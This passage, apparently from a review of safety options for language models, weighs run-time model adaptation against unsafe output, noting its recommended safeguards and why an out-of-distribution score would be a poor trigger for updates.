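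Adapting the model has the weakest support of the four options. Shen and colleagues consider their method most suitable when a detector can recognise the unsafe output and small updates can correct it. They recommend controlled access to the safe texts, limits on the size and number of updates, logs of every change, and human oversight where the stakes are high. An OOD score would be a poor trigger for such updates because a harmless story in Swahili could trigger one, which would push the model towards English sentences from Wikipedia.
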